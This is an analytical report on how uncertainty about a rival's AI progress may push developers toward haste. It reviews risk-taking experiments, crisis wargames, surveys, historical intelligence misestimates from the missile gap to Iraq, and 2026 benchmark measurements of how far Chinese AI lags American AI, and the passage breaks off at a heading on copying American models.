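The study's other findings are exploratory. The researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed, so they are more likely to be coincidences. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The clearest pattern is that players took more risk after their rival did. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. In the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

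The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was significant only when the regression controlled for the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. This may be because Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to take risks from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these associations as causal, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

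After each round, the screen showed players their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position in the race, so nobody had to guess about hidden progress. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people react to a rival they can watch. If people copy risks they see, they might also copy risks they wrongly imagine, but the experiment did not test this.

The experiment also had no solo players, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Only the person who took a risk could suffer from it, whereas an accident with powerful AI could harm everyone. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, without colleagues, regulators or a reputation to protect. To test worst-case assessment directly, a new version would hide the rival's position and give players only a range, such as "between two steps behind you and two steps ahead". If they then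 played as they do when they can see a rival two steps ahead, they would be planning for the worst.

### Crisis games with an unknown opponent

One experiment varied what players knew about a rival's AI, but it concerned war, not the release of AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a 2023 crisis game with 29 people who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised a fictional nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups with identical briefings, except that one group received an estimate of how much AI the rival's military used and the other was told this was unknown. The rival followed a script that escalated in each of three rounds, whatever the players did.

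In the first round, the groups did not differ significantly in which responses they chose or how forceful those responses were. Players who did not know the rival's AI capabilities put more effort into diplomacy and wanted surveillance to find out how the rival was using AI. They also chose mid-level responses more often (60% of choices, against 36%), partly to probe what the rival could do. In the third round, after the rival had attacked both countries with conventional weapons, this group chose a significantly stronger conventional response, arguing for "escalating to de-escalate". The two groups still gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

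The third-round result fits the idea that ignorance about a rival's AI makes people act more forcefully, but it is fragile. CSIS compared the groups on about six measures, and only one difference was significant. If there were no real differences and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). Players also talked within their groups before choosing, so one persuasive person could have changed several answers. The first round is at least as informative, because experienced people responded to uncertainty by talking and gathering intelligence, which would keep fear from leading to haste.

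In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a set of crisis games with 580 players to compare the effects of uncertainty and certainty about cyberweapons. Fear that a rival could hack their nuclear systems did not push players to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence in their own cyberweapons was the bigger problem, because it encouraged aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. However, some players who felt vulnerable wanted to automate nuclear launch decisions or delegate them in advance. Automating launch is closer to hasty deployment than a first strike is, because a government would be relying on a machine to prepare for the worst. But cyberweapons are only loosely comparable to AGI, and players in a crisis lasting days cannot choose to shorten a year of safety testing.

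### Role-playing a race to AGI

RAND has run games that begin with an intelligence report that might prompt a hasty response. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which US intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Participants advise the president. They then learn that an American company believes it has already built AGI and wants government support.

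The participants questioned whether the 12-month timeline was technically believable and wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself. Many favored speeding up American AI through investment, looser energy rules and access to government data, some of it classified. Those who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Participants who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

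All the participants had read the same report about China, so the report cannot explain why they disagreed. Their disagreement followed their views on how bad coming second would be and how dangerous the technology was, which are V and L in the break-even rule for rushing. A frightening report may therefore lead to haste mainly among people who already believe in a large first-mover advantage. However, every run used the alarming report, and without a comparison group that read a reassuring one, the results cannot show how much the report itself increased support for speed.

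Intelligence Rising is a longer game in which players run governments and technology companies through years of AI development. By 2024 its facilitators had overseen 43 games. They describe players in every role competing for researchers, computing power and data. In the games, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it and made the world less stable. Cybersecurity mattered repeatedly, as did international agreements that players struggled to maintain. Running the game made the facilitators more worried about a race, and especially about a war started by fears over AI.

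These are the impressions of people who watched many games. They help show how a race could go wrong, but not how often it would. Suppose that teams cut safety work in 30 of the 43 games. That number would depend on how much speed the rules gave them for doing so, how likely the designers had made an accident, and who had signed up to play. Running another hundred games would make the figure more precise but no more representative of real companies. Rich Girven of RAND describes its exercises as a growing empirical base on how people reason about AGI. That is fair if he means the arguments people find persuasive, but the exercises don't provide probabilities for what a president or chief executive would do.

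### What surveys have asked

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary what people are told about a rival's AI progress and then measure their support for speed or safety. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the nearest precedent, a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Researchers randomly gave some respondents short messages about AI competition with China, including a nationalist argument for staying ahead. Most of the messages barely changed people's views. The exception was a warning about the risks of an arms race, which led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The messages contained different arguments, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of believing that China was close behind.

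More recent surveys measure opinions without trying to change them. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of American adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Pew also found that Americans were three times as likely to name China as the more advanced country as to name the United States, although many were unsure. Even if the people who thought China was ahead were also the most in favor of speed, this would not show that the belief caused the preference, because people who already favor a race may be more willing to believe that their country is losing it.

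Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports strong support for American leadership among 2,000 respondents who rated its importance. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* covers an April survey that made voters choose, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. These results are compatible, because people can want their country to lead and still refuse to sacrifice safety for it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents in seven countries, including China, also favored safety over innovation on average.

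Researchers could test for worst-case assessment directly and cheaply. They could tell one random group that China's best unreleased AI is two months behind America's, tell another that it is a year behind, and tell a third that nobody knows how far behind it is. They would ask everyone whether an American company should release a new model before finishing its safety tests. If the third group answered like the first, that would be evidence of worst-case assessment. The most useful participants would be officials and AI company staff, since voters don't decide when models are released.

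## How accurate past intelligence estimates of secret weapons programs were

Intelligence agencies have often had to estimate weapons programs that a rival was hiding, and in some cases the facts later became known. Comparing the estimates with those facts shows how professionals err when their budgets and careers are at stake, a condition that is hard to reproduce in an experiment. Agencies overestimated some programs and underestimated others, and several of the worst errors came from analysts trying not to repeat an earlier one.

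### The missile gap

The missile gap grew out of an overestimate of Soviet bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers flying past. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the pilots appear to have flown the same ten aircraft in different formations. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the resulting estimate in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Air Force Intelligence assumed that about half the fleet had been in the air. It estimated the Moscow factory's capacity from its floor space, assumed that the Soviets would build a second factory, and predicted about 500 bombers within a few years. American targeting studies suggested that the Soviet Union would need roughly 500 to destroy its targets in the United States, so the figure also seemed to fit Soviet aims.

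CIA economists then looked at photographs of the bombers' tail numbers. The last digits were always between 0 and 4, so the factory was probably making planes in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed. The two agencies were still arguing when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. That November the agencies' joint National Intelligence Estimate said the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. Kaplan writes that Air Force Intelligence had essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

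In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and in June two of the CIA's leading missile analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, accepted this as fact. But the evidence already suggested otherwise. The Soviets had completed only 25 ICBM tests by August 1959, although a panel of outside experts had predicted in late 1958 that they would complete 30 to 40 by July. Inlow later calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. In spring 1960 a working group checked about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range.

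The Air Force replied that American spy planes had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber and missile force, maintained that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Failing to find missiles could not refute this, since a search would also find nothing if they were well hidden.

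Much of the dispute was about whether to estimate what the Soviet Union could build or what it intended to build. Early estimates leaned on capability. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts were now judging Soviet intentions. Senators then questioned CIA director Allen Dulles for hours about why the basis for the estimates had changed. Dulles said that the agency simply had better evidence. As late as June 1961, the State Department's intelligence chief wanted the estimate to include a worst case, the largest force the Soviets could have.

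In August 1960, U.S. intelligence agencies could not agree on the size of the Soviet program. The State Department's text of their estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, acknowledges that there was too little direct evidence to establish it. The Air Force reasoned from Soviet aims, arguing that Moscow would seek outright military superiority. The Army objected that the other agencies were overestimating the program because they dismissed negative evidence as insufficient.

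The table compares three successive estimates with the number of launchers that American analysts later settled on. The figure of 150 comes from a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Launchers in | CIA director or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 4 |
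| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 200 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | 1961 | 10–25 | Joined the majority | About 50 | 4 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | Joined the majority | About 250 | 91 |

In August 1960 the Air Force's forecast of Soviet missile numbers for the following summer was 50 times too high, the CIA's nearly 40 times and the Army and Navy's more than 12 times. The order matches the agencies' interests. A large Soviet missile force would justify more American bombers and missiles for the Air Force, while the Army and Navy were competing for the same money. But budgets don't fully explain the errors, because they should have led the Army and Navy to guess too low. Their forecast for mid-1963 was also too high, at more than twice the true figure.

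All of the agencies had made the same mistake. They correctly judged what the Soviet Union could build, but when they saw it testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, they assumed it would deploy the missile widely. The SS-6 was a good rocket but a clumsy weapon, because crews could not keep it fueled for long and it needed enormous support facilities. In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

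Four kinds of evidence closed the gap:

- In August 1960 the first successful CORONA spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights.
- In October 1960 a new type of missile exploded at the Soviet test range. Analysts gradually worked out that a successor to the SS-6 was on its way.
- In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the ICBM force was practically nonexistent and that Khrushchev was bluffing.
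- In summer 1961 satellites photographed the first deployment sites. These resembled installations at the test range, so analysts now knew what to look for and could rule out many other places.

In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, with the Air Force dissenting. The revised estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), says that analysts had good coverage of just over half of the most likely deployment areas. With that coverage, they made a forecast for mid-1963 that proved correct. They also noted that the Soviets apparently wanted more medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, than analysts had supposed. The United States was ahead in ICBMs by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

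The uncertainty of the estimates alarmed some people, but it made President Eisenhower more skeptical. He had an aide find out what had become of the bomber gap, learned how many assumptions had gone into it, and felt justified in resisting the new scare over Soviet missiles. Analysts at RAND, which worked for the Air Force, never saw how uncertain the estimates were. They tested their conclusions against Soviet attacks with 150 or 250 missiles and thought this cautious, unaware that some agencies expected only 50.

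### The first Soviet atomic bomb

A decade earlier the CIA had made the opposite mistake, underestimating how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Steury (2005) traces its forecasts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946 analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. According to the National Security Archive, they repeated the mid-1953 date again three days before President Truman announced the test.

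The forecast was based on estimates of how much uranium the Soviet Union could get. Geological surveys from before the war showed little high-grade ore there, and the United States and Britain had bought up the supply elsewhere. But the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. The CIA also had good evidence that its figures were wrong. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The only use for that much calcium was in making uranium metal, and it was enough to make up to 60 tons a month. Analysts still trusted the geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet program was struggling.

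Analysts used the American bomb project as their timetable for the Soviet one, which left out what the Soviets had gained from spies, from German scientists and from knowing that a bomb was possible. In June 1947 they calculated a worst case in which the Soviets matched the American pace from then on, and gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested their first bomb four months before that. A planner who had prepared for the official worst case would still have been too late, because it relied on the same faulty assumptions as the main forecast.

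### Corrections that overshot

After the missile gap, American analysts began to underestimate the Soviet missile force. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the analysts' projections in the 1960s failed to recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force. Critics accused the agency of complacency, and in 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, reinterpret the secret evidence. Team B accused the CIA of mirror-imaging by assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear deterrence as Americans did.

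That was a reasonable criticism, but Team B's own forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and they had fewer than half that number. When Team B found no sign of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that the United States had missed. In 1989 a CIA review found that the agency had overestimated the pace of Soviet nuclear modernization from 1974 to 1986, which means its analysts were already too pessimistic when Team B urged them to be more so.

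Western intelligence also underestimated Iraq's nuclear program. American planners began the 1991 Gulf War with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty. Iraq had been enriching uranium partly with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Western analysts had not been looking for it. Iraq turned out to be perhaps a few years from a bomb.

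In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear question. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. Saddam Hussein, like Khrushchev, had benefited from a rival's uncertainty about his weapons. He had let the doubts persist partly to deter Iran, but they later contributed to the invasion.

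Analysts in 2002 knew how badly their predecessors had missed Iraq's earlier program and that Saddam had deceived inspectors before, so a lack of evidence looked to them like successful concealment. Suspicion was sensible given his record, but they were wrong to express far more confidence than the evidence could support.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and secretly began a vast program at about the same time, using genetic engineering to make diseases more useful as weapons. Slides from a book presentation published by CISSM (2013), a security research center at the University of Maryland, describe dozens of facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. The West was suspicious, especially after an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk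 in 1979, and American diplomats protested several times. But Western governments badly underestimated the program until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its main institutes, defected in 1989.

One explanation for the program is that Soviet officials did not believe Nixon. They were willing to cheat, so they assumed the Americans would too. If so, mirror-imaging led to a dangerous weapons program, and there is some evidence that it did. Military scientists knew about the treaty, but their superiors told them that the United States was breaking it. In 1990 a senior official, Lev Zaikov, told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev the same thing in a secret memo. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the program, argue that officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they falsely believed the United States was doing the same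 (*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012).

However, the belief may have come from American disinformation. From about 1965 to mid-1971, the United States used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false information about its biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, these agents added that a covert offensive program was continuing. Believing them was a different error from assuming that Americans think like Soviets.

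It is also unclear whether the belief affected the decision to start the new program. CISSM notes that the available Politburo documents never mention the false reports, that accounts of the 1971 proposal for the program leave them out, and that no informant had heard of them. There were other motives. Soviet biologists wanted money for genetic research and offered the military new weapons to get it. The end of the American program also gave the Soviet Union a chance to gain an advantage its rival had given up. Telling scientists that the Americans were cheating would have been a convenient way to motivate them whether or not their superiors believed it, and the KGB's briefings at Biopreparat included no evidence.

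Documents cannot settle the question, because Russia still keeps all contemporary records of the program secret, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Zilinskas adds that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how leaders made decisions about the program. The evidence suggests that the false belief more likely reinforced the program than caused it. There is no direct evidence that Soviet leaders expected others to cheat because they were willing to cheat themselves.

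### Why analysts err

Mirror-imaging, which Heuer warned CIA analysts about, produced underestimates in two of these cases. Analysts expected the Soviets to follow the American timetable for the bomb and did not expect Iraq to use a method that Americans had abandoned. Team B showed that telling analysts to assume the rival is different does not solve the problem, because they still need evidence about how it is different.

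A second error, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in his work on how states misread one another, is to infer what a rival intends to do from what it can do. In the late 1950s many American strategists judged that the Soviets would probably threaten an attack once they had enough missiles on paper. The Air Force made the reverse inference, assuming that the Soviets wanted superiority and concluding that they must be building the missiles to achieve it. An analyst who makes both inferences can use each to support the other without any new evidence. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, insisted that the Soviets must have carried out more than the six ICBM tests the CIA had detected, partly because he thought six were too few for the force the CIA itself was predicting.

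Analysts may also expect more blame for missing a threat than for overstating one. If missing a threat would damage an analyst's career nine times as much as a false alarm, warning would be safer for the analyst whenever the chance of a real threat was above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. An analyst who believed the chance was 15% would sound the alarm, and would be wrong 85% of the time.

The historical record partly supports the view that analysts are blamed more for understating a threat than for overstating it. The CIA abolished the office that had missed the Soviet bomb, and its critics cited that failure above all, although they had many other complaints. In 1960, senators attacked Dulles for lowering an estimate that was still far too high. But the 2002 Iraq estimate led to harsh public inquiries, so overstatement can also bring blame, though it may come later, after leaders have acted.

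*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that analysts, generals and politicians can also draw different conclusions from the same uncertainty. During the missile gap, anyone allowed to read the agencies' dissents could at least see those differences.

### Why these cases give no error rate for AI

The overestimates and underestimates above are not a reliable guide to how often each occurs. Historians write more about spectacular failures than about correct estimates of dull programs. Overestimates are also easier to discover, because satellites or inspectors can expose them, while a program that nobody suspected may stay hidden for decades. The cases are not independent either, since the failure over Iraq in 1991 helped cause the one in 2002. Even a single estimate can be wrong in both directions, as when analysts overstated Soviet ICBMs and understated the demand for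 medium-range missiles.

A better test would compare the stated probabilities with the outcomes for every estimate an agency made on a subject, including the routine ones. For this, agencies would have to record numerical probabilities and later release them.

AI differs from missiles in ways that make both overestimates and underestimates possible. An ICBM in 1961 needed a large launch site near a railway, so a satellite could eventually show that a region had none. For AI, analysts can count mostly inputs, such as the chip factories and electricity that the historian Niall Ferguson lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). Counting inputs misled both agencies in the earlier cases. The Air Force counted factory space and overestimated the bombers, while the CIA counted uranium ore and underestimated the bomb. Analysts can infer from inputs what a rival could do only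 if the count is complete, and they cannot infer what it has chosen to do.

In some respects, AI programs are more like the Soviet biological weapons program than the Soviet missile program. The biological laboratories did some civilian work as cover, and their most important products were too small to photograph. However, outsiders can test many AI models, which they could never do with Soviet missiles or microbes. Timing may be the larger problem, because analysts took four years to correct the missile gap estimate and a new generation of AI can arrive in months. Even a correction that took one year could come after leaders had decided whether to rush deployment.

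## Measurements of how far Chinese AI is behind American AI

Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so American analysts can test them directly. Even so, estimates in 2026 of how far the best Chinese AI was behind the best American AI ranged from a few weeks to about eight months. The gap changed during the year, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in how people measure it.

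The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to hurry. Suppose an American company is considering a six-month delay to finish safety tests. If its Chinese rival is eight months behind and keeps up its pace, the company will still be two months ahead when the delay ends. If the rival is two months behind, it will catch up two months into the delay. In the break-even rule for rushing, p (the chance that the rival catches up during the delay) is near zero in the first case and near one in the second.

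### From test scores to a single gap

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. In April the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The table compares DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on six of them with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (CAISI, 2026).

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Difference in points |
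|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | High school competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |

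The two models are level on some benchmarks and very far apart on others. The mathematics test is too easy to separate them, because both solve nearly every problem. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad has the same limitation. AFP reported in July that AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 100% on it. This shows that Chinese developers can build systems that strong in competition mathematics, but not whether those systems are better or worse than an American one that would also solve every problem.

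To combine the benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

so an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 has an ability of 1,260 and V4 Pro has 800. On a task with a difficulty of 1,260, GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time and V4 Pro about 7% of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. On an easy task with a difficulty of 400, they succeed 99% and 91% of the time, and the difference is only 8 points. The same gap in ability therefore looks small on easy tests and large on hard ones.

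CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it didn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. But its decision to weight five subject areas equally is a judgment, and it means that hacking, where V4 Pro is weakest, counts as much as mathematics, where V4 Pro is level with American models.

### Turning points into months

CAISI expresses the gap as time by finding the older American model whose performance is closest to the Chinese model's. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI reports a lag of about eight months. In DeepSeek's own published tests, V4 Pro performed as well as models only two months old. The two estimates differ only because they are based on different tests.

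Even people who agree on the tests can get different numbers of months. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its own index of capability. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used it to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. From January to May 2026 they were behind by an average of 8 index points, which could mean any of the following:

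- Four months, which is the average delay that Edwards and Emberson report.
- Seven months at the long-run pace of the best models, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year (8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7).
- Eight months by release dates, because 8 points is also roughly the difference between GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

These figures can all be correct, because progress comes in jumps. When an American company releases a much stronger model, the gap in points widens that day, but the time since American models passed the best Chinese score stays the same.

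Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. In December 2025, Epoch's index gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6, a gap of about six months at the long-run pace of improvement. If GPT-5.2's true score were at the bottom of its error range and DeepSeek-V3.2's at the top, the gap would be under two months. If the reverse were true, it would be about 14 months. Both extremes are unlikely because they require the two scores to be wrong in opposite directions, but the six-month estimate could easily be off by several months.

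Percentages are the least informative way to state the gap. V4 Pro's ability score is 37% below GPT-5.5's, but if CAISI added 1,000 points to every ability and difficulty score, the gap would shrink to 20% without changing the predicted success rates. A reported gap of 3% therefore means little unless the reader knows the scale used.

### Kimi K3 and the figures for late 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 57 points on its index, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). K3 also came first on Arena's coding leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means winning about 57% of direct comparisons.

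Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 replaced it in June, so by one count Anthropic's public models had been ahead of K3 for only a few weeks. But K3 also beat GPT-5.5, and a tester who matched K3 with that model, as CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, would report a lag of about three months.

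Chinese AI compared less well in tests of hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and it did better than GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a month earlier. The assessment is preliminary and covers only hacking.

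ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind newer American models. Measurements made on the day of a Chinese release tend to show the gap at its narrowest. If Moonshot is three months behind on release day and releases a major model every six months, the gap will grow to nine months just before its next release, unless another Chinese company releases a stronger model in between.

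Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, has tracked the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports its estimates of 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports Bloomberg's later estimate of about 3% and the 2.7% that Stanford University's AI Index found in March. The table lists the main 2026 figures by date.

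| When | Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford's AI Index | Best American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| April | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | About 8 months |
| January–May | Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| June–July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| July | UK AISI | Open-weight models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
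| October | Bloomberg Intelligence | Best American and Chinese models | About 3% |

The estimates in months are easier to interpret than the percentages, but none covers the Chinese models released since August. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a figure of up to nine months, which is a forecast of what new American restrictions might do rather than a test result.

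### Counting chips and data centers

Analysts can also compare the resources each country puts into AI, such as chips and power. These limit what a secret program could train, but they are a poor guide to how good a particular model is. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute, but its index score was only 2.4 points higher, which is about two months of progress. Epoch labels the Grok 4 figure speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 still used about 12 times as much compute.

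A count based on legal chip sales to China also misses smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which makes China look weaker than it is. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that a company ran Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center for the Chinese company Alibaba. Treating every chip in China as equally useful has the opposite effect. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that domestic chips often need different software, so developers lose time adapting their models to each kind.

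Stanford's index also counts each country's notable models, 50 American and 30 Chinese, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). This count doesn't measure the gap between the two countries' best models.

### What public scores miss

Several things can make the public estimate of the American lead too small or too large.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimated American lead |
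|---|---|
| American companies have stronger models they haven't released | Too small |
| Chinese companies have stronger models they haven't released | Too large |
| Chinese developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks | Too small |
| Testers don't get the best performance out of Chinese models | Too large |
| Chinese developers copy the outputs of American models | Accurate for current skills, too small for the ability to advance alone |
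| Chinese companies use smuggled or rented chips | No effect on test scores, too large in counts of chips |

Unreleased models matter most for worst-case assessment, because they are what a fearful planner has to imagine. If both countries progress at a similar pace, then

real gap = public gap + American delay − Chinese delay

where each delay is how long developers keep a finished model to themselves. A forum comment from spring 2026, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, works through a real case. Kimi K2.6 came out in April and slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, which was less than two months older. But Anthropic already had a much stronger model, Mythos, running internally in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only a week or two before releasing it. The commenter concluded that the true gap was about six months.

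The formula also shows how much secrecy the worst case requires. If the public gap is six months and the American delay is three, Chinese developers would have to withhold their best models for nine months for China to be secretly level. The commercial developers don't seem to do this. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in the report carried by the Business Times, that Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.2, hoped to finish training its next flagship model and release it before the end of the same year. A secret government program would have no customers to win and no reason to publish, so the commercial developers' behavior can't rule one out.

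Chinese officials may be more uncertain about hidden models than American officials are, because they have to guess what American companies are holding back, while American officials can ask. The Mythos case gives Chinese officials good reason to think that the strongest American models are not public.

Tuning to benchmarks is easier to check, because testers can write new questions and keep them private. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on public science questions (91% each), but scored 42% to Opus 4.8's 61% on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Tuning probably explains only part of this gap, because GLM-5.2 was also well behind on public tests of hacking and software repair. It may be weaker at long practical tasks than at answering questions.

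Poor test conditions can also cause the opposite error, making a model look weaker than it is. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.AI recommends. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not try special methods to improve their performance. Small changes in testing matter even when the same agency is involved. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21% on the browser-hacking test, with a margin of about one point, and its joint assessment with the British two weeks later gave the model 24%.

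### Copying American models

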